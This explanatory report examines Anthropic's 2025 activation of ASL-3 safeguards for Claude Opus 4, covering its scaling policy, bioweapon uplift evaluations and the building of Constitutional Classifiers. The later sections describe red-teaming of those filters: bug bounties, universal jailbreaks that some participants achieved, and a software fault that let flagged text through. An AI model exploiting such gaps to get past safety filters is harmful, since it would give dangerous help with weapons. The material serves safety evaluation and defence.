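# Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 activation as a precedent for triggered safeguards and release timing

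## What was Anthropic bound to do when a model neared a danger threshold?

On 22 May 2025 the American AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable large language model, under a set of protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had released every earlier Claude model under a lighter baseline, ASL-2. The ASL-3 protections are meant to prevent people from using a model to build weapons of mass destruction and thieves from copying it. Anthropic activated them although it had not established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them.

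Anthropic activated ASL-3 under rules it had already published. The activation is therefore a real example of safety obligations that take effect once a model reaches a stated level of ability, which people mostly discuss in the abstract. Similar obligations may come to apply to AI systems that automate AI research, and whether they would slow development is an open question. How useful the 2025 activation is for answering it depends first on what the rules required at the time.

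### The policy and its two standards

Anthropic set out the rules in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which covers catastrophic risk and was first issued in September 2023. Version 2.2 (Anthropic, 2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, and stayed in force until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the whole system with version 3.0. The policy was voluntary throughout. Anthropic (2026) later described its principle as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company brings in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability.

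If a model reached a Capability Threshold, a level of ability that Anthropic specified in advance, the policy called for the Required Safeguards, the protections set for that threshold. The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 was CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic's test compared what these people could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The policy assumed that they had funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is hard to make in practice.

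There were two kinds of safeguards because a malicious person can misuse a dangerous model in two ways. They can persuade the model to help them through the ordinary product, or they can steal its weights, the numerical parameters that hold what it has learned. A thief who has the weights can run the model on outside machines and, as Anthropic noted in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), bypass the company's monitoring and safeguards.

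The ASL-3 Deployment Standard required Anthropic to make the released model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question", and to show this under seven headings. Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, and have testers attack the system to demonstrate that realistic adversaries were highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently. It also needed ways to repair breaches quickly, monitor performance, vet any trusted users who got a less restricted version, and cover models running on partners' platforms. Anthropic did not specify a numerical pass mark for the attack testing, how many hours it should take, how much access testers should have, or what would count as failure.

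The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against theft by most attackers. These included activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some of its own employees (version 2.2 had just narrowed which ones), and state programmes using broad, untargeted techniques. The standard did not cover states that target Anthropic specifically, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected that meeting the standard would take 5 to 10 per cent of its staff. ASL-2 required it only to thwart most opportunistic thieves.

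CBRN-3 required both the ASL-3 Security Standard and the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic set safeguards separately for each threshold, and its first threshold for automated AI research required ASL-3 security but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

### From the first test to the release decision

The procedure began with a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full testing. A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold increase in Effective Compute, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in techniques for drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Effective Compute accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, so a fourfold increase means that the model performs as well on relevant tasks as the older model would have with four times the training computation. Anthropic counted the other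 improvements in calendar time because it had no better metric. It lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024, saying that its teams were spending their time running tests instead of improving them. If a model met neither condition, testing could stop there unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, wanted more.

A model that met one of them went on to a comprehensive assessment, and here Anthropic placed the burden of proof on the case for safety. It had to show that the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", meaning improvements that a moderately resourced group could add to a finished model. The showing had four parts:

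- a compelling case that the company had mapped the likeliest and most damaging threats;
- test results giving strong evidence that the model lacked the skills these threats require;
- a serious effort to draw those skills out, using versions of the model without its safety training, since an attacker might remove that training or get round it;
- an informal forecast of how much further training and technique would raise the results before the next round of tests.

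Anthropic aimed to finish all this, including the decision, within about a month.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document published with Claude Opus 4, outlines how the assessment ran in practice. The company's Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote up its findings, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team then criticised. The Frontier Red Team tested snapshots from several points in training, some of them with the safeguards removed. Because different snapshots did best in different fields, the final report included every score that any snapshot had reached. This cautious approach makes it harder to conclude that a model is below the danger threshold.

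A model stayed at ASL-2 if Anthropic could show that it had not crossed the threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic had to act as though it had. This rule was central to the 2025 episode because it required Anthropic to act when it could not rule out that a model could help build a weapon, even without proof that it could. In a footnote, Anthropic warned of a possibly long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but the company would still be unable to rule the danger out. Anthropic also read the policy as allowing it to do more than was required, and relied on that reading in its 22 May announcement, which described the RSP as allowing a higher standard than the company was sure it needed.

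Once a model counted as having crossed a threshold, two pieces of work ran in parallel. One was the safeguards assessment, in which Anthropic had to write a Safeguards Report for each standard, making an affirmative case that its measures met the requirements. How demanding this was depended heavily on how the standard was interpreted. In the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the public version of one such report, Anthropic adopted what it called a largely qualitative reading, which required it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly.

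The other part was a follow-up capability assessment to confirm that the model did not need ASL-4, the next level up. For weapons, this meant checking that the model had not reached CBRN-4, the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. Claude Opus 4 passed this check. A model that failed would have needed safeguards that Anthropic had not yet specified, beyond indicating that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states.

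The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below the thresholds and whether the safeguards sufficed. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the reports and any feedback with Anthropic's Board of Directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that the company consults on changes to the policy. Neither body had to approve a release, and no other outside party had a say in it. Anthropic did commit to notifying the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, and to commissioning a review about once a year of whether it had followed its procedures. Where the policy's text was unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decided how to interpret it.

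### If the safeguards were not ready

If a model needed ASL-3 protections before they were ready, Anthropic's first recourse was interim measures that were faster or simpler to put in place but gave the same level of assurance. For a released model, the company might block certain responses, send questions in a dangerous field to a weaker model, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, it might keep the weights on an isolated network built only for that purpose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve such measures but had to share the plan with the Board and the Trust. Among options that were safe enough, Anthropic committed to choosing the one that disrupted customers least.

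If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would replace the deployed model with a less capable one until it could meet the Deployment Standard. If security was inadequate, it would delete the model's weights. Anthropic expected to need these steps rarely, given the interim measures available.

Until it met the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic would also not train any model that was as capable as the one requiring the standard, or more capable. The company would track a new model's abilities during pretraining, the long first phase of training, and pause the run if the new model matched the earlier one in Effective Compute. The pause would last until Anthropic had put the security in place and established that it was sufficient. A new run could therefore begin and continue for some time before Anthropic had to pause it.

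The policy contained two barriers. A release gate blocked the public release of a model until safeguards were in place, and a training gate blocked the training of equally or more capable models. To release a model treated as having reached CBRN-3, Anthropic had to meet both the Deployment Standard and the Security Standard. To continue training, it had to meet only the Security Standard, as a footnote in the policy specified.

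| Standards in place | Release gate | Training gate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Open, after the ASL-4 check | Open, after the ASL-4 check |
| Security only | Shut, unless interim measures give equal assurance | Open |
| Deployment only | Shut, unless interim measures give equal assurance | Shut |

The asymmetry probably exists because a model in training has no customers who might misuse it, but its weights already exist and someone could steal them. If the filters on a finished model ran three months late, Anthropic would lose three months of sales but could train the successor in the meantime. Its staff could probably keep using the finished model too, since the company required access controls and monitoring for internal use instead of the intensive attack testing it required for general release. If security ran three months late, Anthropic might also have to stop work on the successor. Whether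 rules of this kind slow AI development, rather than delay products, therefore depends mainly on the security requirement for training.

Even the release requirement had some flexibility. Anthropic allowed interim measures in "any scenario" in which it could not implement the required safeguards immediately, which seems to cover a model awaiting its first release as well as one that customers already have. On this reading, Anthropic could have released a model before its filters were ready by crudely blocking wide areas of biology, as long as the block was as protective as the required safeguards. Users would have had more questions refused instead of waiting longer for the model. Anthropic listed no comparable substitute for the training pause.

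### The competitor footnote

A footnote to the clause on policy changes qualified these commitments. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its Required Safeguards if another leading developer passed a Capability Threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so created a serious risk for the world. Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small by comparison. If it lowered its safeguards, the company would acknowledge the overall level of risk, including the risk from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

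In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI in 2026, Williams and Freund called this an "escape clause" that made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle. They also described how it had widened. In 2023 Anthropic had considered loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the policy's second version on, a competitor's failure to match the safeguards could be enough if the resulting risk was serious.

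The idea predated Anthropic's text. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy for version 3.0, recalled that METR, the non-profit that first proposed such policies, had recommended a similar clause in its introductory post. METR's version was stricter. Before it continued scaling, a developer had to exhaust other ways of preventing the risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation, and it had to state openly that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's footnote included advocacy alongside the lowering of safeguards but did not make it a precondition.

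Anthropic could also amend the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose the change, the Board had to approve it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish it before it took effect. Karnofsky stressed that the company had always had this power. But he granted that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally under some conditions, and he held the company responsible for that impression.

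## Why did Anthropic activate ASL-3 without finding that the threshold had been crossed?

Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 before it knew what its tests of Claude Opus 4 would show. In February 2025 it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it judged far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to stay at ASL-2. But the model had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work and had given trial participants some help, and Anthropic expected its models to approach or cross the threshold soon. Anthropic wrote in its report on the activation that, after that launch, it decided to put stronger protections on its next, most advanced model "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary".

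Anthropic gave two reasons. It wanted to be able to apply the protections before a model required them, and it wanted to start early because it expected refining them to take a long time. Both reasons would have applied equally to a model that later turned out to be harmless.

By the day of the release, Anthropic also had an obligation to act under version 2.2 of its policy, because its tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic's own accounts differ in emphasis. Its 22 May announcement presented the step as a proactive choice that the policy allowed. A later post on biological risk still called the decision precautionary but explained it by the test results. The two accounts are compatible if preparing the protections and activating them are treated as separate decisions. "Precautionary" fits the first better, because the protections were still optional when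 Anthropic chose to prepare them in early 2025. They became compulsory once the tests had failed to clear the model.

### What the tests could show

Anthropic uses rule-out tests, which can show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests, which can show that it has crossed one. A rule-out test works because a model that does badly on it lacks something the threat requires. Rule-in tests set a higher bar and take much more work, typically requiring a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, and it gave these priority for the Claude 4 models. This limited what it could conclude, because a good result on a rule-out test shows little more than that the test can no longer establish that the model is below the threshold.

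The published evidence also covers less than the threshold does. CBRN-3 includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic ran its own tests only on biological ones, which it considered the most likely source of a very large catastrophe. It relied on the British and American government AI institutes for analysis of chemical weapons, and on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological weapons. That agency gives Anthropic only high-level results, which Anthropic does not publish.

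Anthropic's bioweapons acquisition uplift trial was the test closest to the wording of the threshold. Groups of 8 to 10 outside participants had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The control group averaged 25 ± 13 per cent and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 ± 13 per cent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Every participant still made critical failures.

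In its threat analysis, Anthropic had set the limit of acceptable risk at an uplift of 2.8 times and the start of significant additional risk at 5 times. Claude Opus 4 was below the first limit, but Anthropic said the result was too close to rely on. This seems right, because the control group scored 25 per cent, so an uplift of 2.8 times corresponds to a score of 70 per cent. That is only seven points above the Opus 4 average, well inside the margin of error for such small groups.

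The upper line was impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25 per cent and five times that is 125 per cent. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points. The control group did so well that the trial could show that the model was not dangerous or leave the question open, but it could hardly have shown that the model was dangerous. Anthropic also regarded written plans as a much weaker proxy for real events, in which people need materials, practical skill and persistence.

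A second group of Deloitte staff, all with long experience in biosecurity, spent three days in extended conversations with the models, looking for places where the models would help an attacker overcome a difficulty. The exercise had no pass mark, and the testers instead wrote a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. They noted that Claude Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have caused many attackers to fail. Several outside testers told Anthropic that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

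Anthropic also used two long virology tasks, which a model carried out as an agent, using software tools over many steps. Anthropic had developed them with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science, and each covered both workflow design and laboratory protocols. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a score below 0.5 ruled a model out, a score above 0.8 ruled it in, and anything between called for additional evaluation. Claude Opus 4, with five attempts at each task, scored 0.83 on the first and 0.72 on the second. On a strict reading, the first score ruled the model in. Anthropic wrote that the results increased its level of concern but drew no further conclusion from them.

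The remaining tests helped less:

- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 did better than experts on 17, ten short of Anthropic's line and one fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed. Anthropic thought the human grading unreliable.
- On a set of virology questions with images, it beat the expert average of 22.1 per cent, but so had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the test no longer separated one model from another.
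- On four tasks from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical biology, it reached human level on three. The line was all four.
- No model completed a test of getting round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

Anthropic could with some confidence rule out CBRN-4, the higher threshold for help to state programmes, while CBRN-3 remained unresolved. On questions about unusual biological engineering, Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error. An outside expert who questioned Claude Opus 4 for two days found it about as capable as the older model.

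### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

On the same day Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the new protections. The results for the three models, as Anthropic reported them, look like this:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 |
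| First virology task | Out below 0.5, in above 0.8 | Lower than both | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Second virology task | Out below 0.5, in above 0.8 | Lower than both | 0.635 | 0.72 |
| Weapons knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 18 | 17 | 17 |

Anthropic argued largely by comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 gave novices little more help than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared, and Deloitte's testers found the two similar and both clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4. The uplift trial supports this argument fairly well, since the Sonnet 4 group averaged 42 per cent, with a margin of 11 points, far short of the 70 per cent that would have reached the threshold.

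The virology scores are harder to reconcile with the decision. Both fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme asked for additional evaluation. Anthropic noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the rule-in line, but ruling the model out required meeting the stricter rule-out line. Anthropic went further in its activation report, writing that the model "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. That description was generous, since the model had scored 0.635 on a scale where 0.5 was the limit for clearing it. The uplift trial was the best evidence in the model's favour, but it had used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the finished one. The company planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome. Relying on that expectation was reasonable for a commercial model of middling ability, but it fell some way short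 of the strong evidence that the policy asked for.

Anthropic pooled scores from different training snapshots, which is relevant to both verdicts. The scores on the second virology task, for instance, are the highest that any snapshot reached. For part of that task, Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with a "helpful-only" version, one without the safety training, because the main model had refused to answer. On the first virology task, however, the finished, safety-trained models scored higher than the helpful-only versions.

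Pooling results across snapshots works for automated tests, which a company can easily rerun on each snapshot. A trial with human participants takes days and has to use whichever version exists at the time. Pooling is a cautious way to treat the automated tests, which are the weaker evidence, but it did not help with the uplift trial, where Claude Sonnet 4's result may be too low.

### The evidence nine months later

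Anthropic called the activation provisional. It was still studying whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, and said it might remove them if the model did not. It had still not settled the question in February 2026, when it wrote in its first periodic Risk Report that its models under ASL-3 protections "potentially do meet" the threshold, and that it was highly uncertain about this.

Scores on the automated tests had risen. The best Claude results on the two virology tasks were now 0.89 and 0.912, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model of the time, exceeded human level on all four LAB-Bench tasks. But Anthropic had not repeated the uplift trial or the Deloitte conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, so the entries for both were still those of Claude Opus 4. It now gave ASL-3 protections to every model at least about as capable overall as Claude Opus 4, and kept the expensive uplift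 trials for weaker models whose status was in doubt. This is a sensible use of a testing budget, since a trial on the strongest model would not change how Anthropic protected it, but it also means that the company stopped running its most direct test on the models most likely to be dangerous.

Anthropic called this situation the "zone of ambiguity" in the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy. Its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results did not make a convincing case that the risk was high either. Holden Karnofsky made the same point about the 2025 activation, saying that more than nine months of significant effort had produced no compelling evidence of high risk.

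More quick tests would not have settled whether the threshold had been crossed. In the Risk Report, Anthropic said it did not know how skilled a real attacker would be, how closely its harmless proxy tasks resemble the dangerous ones, or how much tacit knowledge matters. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and can't easily get from text. If it is the main obstacle, a model that answers every question correctly may still help a novice very little. Experts disagree about whether it is, and the way to find out is to test novices in a laboratory.

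Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive trial of this kind, with ambiguous results, but did not name it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, six days before Anthropic's post, but this may not be the same trial, since Karnofsky described the results of the one he had in mind as still forthcoming. The research organisation Active Site ran the published trial in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, randomly assigning 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off. In 39 four-hour sessions over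 eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the reconstruction of a virus. Staff who did not know which group each participant was in assessed the results.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 people managed it (5.2 per cent), and in the internet group 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent). The difference is statistically meaningless. On the easiest of the three, growing cells, the AI group did better, by 68.8 per cent to 55.3, which narrowly missed significance. People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the event, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. (The top of this range is close to Anthropic's 2.8,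 but the two figures measure different things, one success at the bench and the other marks for a written plan.)

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, by Hong and colleagues' estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as a worst case, but it is still evidence against large uplift for novices in mid-2025. Most of the experts they surveyed had expected more uplift; on average, the specialists and practised forecasters predicted completion rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

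*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 trial, by contrast tested novices on biology problems that need no laboratory. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, an odds ratio of 4.16. The two trials together suggest that models help novices a great deal with knowledge but rather little with physical laboratory work, as one would expect if tacit knowledge is a real barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, dispute that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. A single case is weak evidence about novices in general, but the policy is concerned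 with rare, determined people, and a trial of paid students may reveal little about them.

Forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range after they saw the Active Site results and one another's forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. By then, however, the models tested were old. Developers had launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's co-authors.

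Anthropic has since moved towards treating the threshold as met, though it remains guarded about the evidence. Its newer policy separates known chemical and biological weapons, a category close to the old CBRN-3, from novel ones. The news site gentic.news reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the threshold had been met for known weapons but not for novel ones, and that it deployed protections for both. In a September 2026 threat report quoted by the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic wrote that for today's models "the evidence is no longer certain" and that it could not repeat an earlier assurance. The two statements are compatible if "met" is a working classification. In the threat report, Anthropic was still unable to rule out the risk, sixteen months after it first said this about Claude Opus 4.

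### What precaution does to a trigger

A rule that required a finding that the threshold had been crossed would not have triggered the safeguards in May 2025 or, on Anthropic's reading of the evidence, by February 2026. According to METR's post, the gap between finishing a model's training and its planned release is days or a few weeks, whereas the Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run and cost 1.9 million dollars. Under a rule that waited for such a trial, Anthropic could have sold several generations of models without the protections, all of them more capable than the one it released in May 2025.

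METR concludes that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and should decide when to start building separately from when the safeguards must work reliably. Anthropic did roughly this in 2025. METR would still run the trials, perhaps twice a year, to check the quick tests and tighten safeguards afterwards if necessary. The proposal covers only releases that a company can reverse and cases where a few months of extra risk are tolerable.

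The drawback of activating safeguards as a precaution is that it relies on the developer's discretion. Anthropic chose to protect its "next, most advanced model", and it also decided which model that would be and when to release it. Its numerical limits did not determine the outcome. One model was placed under ASL-3 although its uplift of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, while the other was placed under ASL-2 with a score of 0.635, above the limit of 0.5. Both judgements are defensible, but an outsider who had only the limits and the scores would not have predicted either.

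In 2025 Anthropic used this discretion in favour of safety, but the conditions were easy, since it later described the costs of ASL-3 to the company as reasonable. A developer that would have to give up a product to meet the safeguards could use the same discretion to conclude from an unclear result that the threshold has not been crossed. gentic.news argues that when a rule requires positive evidence of danger, the difficulty of measurement creates a bias towards "not crossed". Anthropic tried to remove that bias in version 2.2 by putting the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe, but the treatment of Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that the bias can return when a developer decides how much proof is enough.

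Acting on precaution also makes it harder for a developer to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when it reached a threshold, it would protect its own model and take the evidence to governments and other companies to prompt collective action. In February 2026 it acknowledged that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". If a model were shown to help novices build weapons, every developer with a similar model would have to respond. But Anthropic's statement that it could not rule this out reflects its own tests and tolerance for risk, so a competitor can accept it and carry on as before. Since February 2026, competitors can also cite a large randomised trial that found no significant effect on its main measure.

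Anthropic reports that some other companies have since followed its example by installing similar filters against biological weapons, even though no one had proved that a threshold had been crossed. Weak evidence was only part of what held back binding rules. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, which a clear finding might not have changed.

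## What had to be built, and how long did it take?

Anthropic took between three and twenty months to prepare ASL-3, depending on the starting date. It first defined the level on 19 September 2023, 611 days before it released Claude Opus 4. It published its plans for the safeguards on 15 October 2024, 219 days before the release. It decided to use them on its next model only after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, at most 87 days before the release.

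The starting point matters to any argument about future rules, because people can cite the 87 days to argue that developers can build safeguards quickly, or the 20 months to argue that safeguards hold developers up. The useful figure is the lead time, the time from the start of serious work on a safeguard until it is ready. ASL-3 had several lead times, because Anthropic began its parts on different dates and found some much harder than others.

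### Three starting points

| Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Defined ASL-3 in the first version of its policy |
| May 2024 | Reported early progress on classifiers and on access to model weights |
| Two months in 2024 | Paid outside testers to attack a prototype of the classifiers |
| 15 October 2024 | Published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards |
| January 2025 | Published its research on the classifiers |
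| 3 to 10 February 2025 | Invited the public to attack a version built for chemical weapons |
| 24 February 2025 | Launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2, and afterwards decided to protect its next model under ASL-3 |
| Before the May launch | Ran a bug bounty on the ASL-3 classifiers, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet behind them |
| 22 May 2025 | Released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |

For security, the 2023 date is the fairest start. Anthropic said in the first version of its policy that it was already preparing the ASL-3 measures and had begun implementing some of those for security, so 20 months is, if anything, slightly short. It also knew roughly what it would have to build, because it had committed to automated misuse detection, special access for vetted users, rapid repair of weaknesses, controls that require more than one person's approval, and staff computers that run only permitted software.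 It expected ASL-3 to bring "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and the activation came within that time.

When Anthropic published its plans in October 2024, it wrote that its teams were already building the deployment safeguards and that many of the security measures were in place. The 219 days from publication to activation are therefore a poor measure of how long the work took, but the plans are useful for checking what the company later delivered.

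Anthropic had done much of the hardest work by 24 February 2025. It had published its classifier method and had finished testing it in public two weeks earlier. In the 87 days left before activation, it turned a tested prototype and a partly built security programme into a working system for one commercial model. A developer starting from nothing could not expect to move that quickly.

The classifiers seem to have needed a lead time of at least a year. *Anthropic Reflections on Our Responsible Scaling Policy*, a progress report from May 2024, describes the company's plans to scale up its classifier research, so some of that research was under way twelve months before the launch. Anthropic was already using a simpler classifier to identify harmful prompts and answers in September 2023.

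### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's main new defence against misuse was a pair of filters called Constitutional Classifiers, each of which is a language model. One checks what the user writes, the other checks Claude's answer as it appears, and either can stop the exchange.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers trained the filters without collecting real examples of misuse. They began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the filters should allow and what they should block. For example, the list allows explaining school chemistry but blocks acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers for every item. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known attacks, and they had a model invent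 further attacks. Then they mixed in harmless material from contractors and trained the filters on all of it.

The output filter is harder to design because it must assess an answer before it is complete. Users see Claude's answer word by word and would not want to wait for the whole text to be checked first. After each token (a word or part of a word), the filter estimates from the text so far the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the answer stops.

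Sharma and colleagues first trained the filter by scoring its estimate at each token, which keeps training stable. They then gradually shifted to scoring its highest estimate so far, because in real use a single high estimate is enough to cut an answer off, and the filter cannot reverse that decision.

Synthetic examples made this part of the work fast. To cover a new kind of weapon, the researchers could edit the list and generate new training data instead of collecting real examples, which would have been scarce and dangerous to handle. Testing the filters took much longer because people had to attack them.

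### Two rounds of attack by outsiders

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and 183 actively participated. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the attacks over two months, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400.

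Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Across all their attempts, the best participant got answers as detailed as an unprotected model's to six of the ten questions. One reported jailbreak seemed to work, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let text through for a moment after the classifier had flagged it. Anthropic therefore had to test that software as well as the classifier.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. This makes the result less impressive, because a filter that blocks so much will block most attacks too. To make the prototype usable, the researchers greatly extended the list of harmless subjects, reset the limits and built the filters from a smaller model. They then ran 10,000 synthetic attacks on the new version, of which 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without the filters.

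In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a model protected by its classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the web post that accompanied the research, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours on this in a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with something close to it. Anthropic later estimated that each of the four had needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

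How reassuring this is depends on the attacker. The participants had an automatic grader that checked whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful, whereas a real novice could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it would have fixed them. But the participants had only seven days, and Anthropic's threat model assumes an attacker who persists for weeks or months.

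Testing took time because Anthropic had to recruit people, let them try to get past the filters, and then rebuild the filters. More computing power would not have shortened the first two steps much. Money was not the constraint, as Anthropic paid out about $95,000 in the first programme and $55,000 in the second.

### What the filters cost to run

The improved filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 of them, and it was not statistically significant.

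Both figures apply to filters that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with the prototype's broader list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the filters wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic, roughly four times as much as the chemical-only filters. These averages don't show that people with legitimate questions about chemistry met noticeably more refusals than other users.

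Anthropic did not publish equivalent figures for the filters it launched with Claude Opus 4. Its 22 May announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes the added computation only as "moderate", based on pre-launch tests.

The cost has since fallen steeply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first made the system dearer. They replaced the two separate filters with one that reads the question and the answer together, which was harder to fool but cost about 50 per cent more. They then brought the cost down in two steps:

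- A small filter now checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about a tenth, to a larger and more accurate filter. Because the small filter never refuses anything itself, it can afford to be oversensitive. With newer models and better engineering, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4.
- A linear probe then took over the first check. This is a very simple classifier that works on the numbers Claude has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost nothing to the bill. It reduced the cost by a further factor of eight.

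Together these let the new system use less than 1/40 of the compute of the more demanding version, and so about 1/27 of the compute of the design before it. If that design added roughly 24 per cent to total compute, the new one adds about 1 per cent. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured the two systems with different models. In a trial on live traffic, the new system flagged one exchange in 2,000.

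Cunningham and colleagues also found serious weaknesses in the earlier generation of filters, which was the main reason for the redesign.

All this happened within eight months of the launch. An estimate of ASL-3's lasting computing overhead based on the figures available in May 2025 would have been more than ten times too high. The first version of a safeguard is likely to use the most resources, because nobody has yet had a reason to make it efficient.

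### The layers behind the filters

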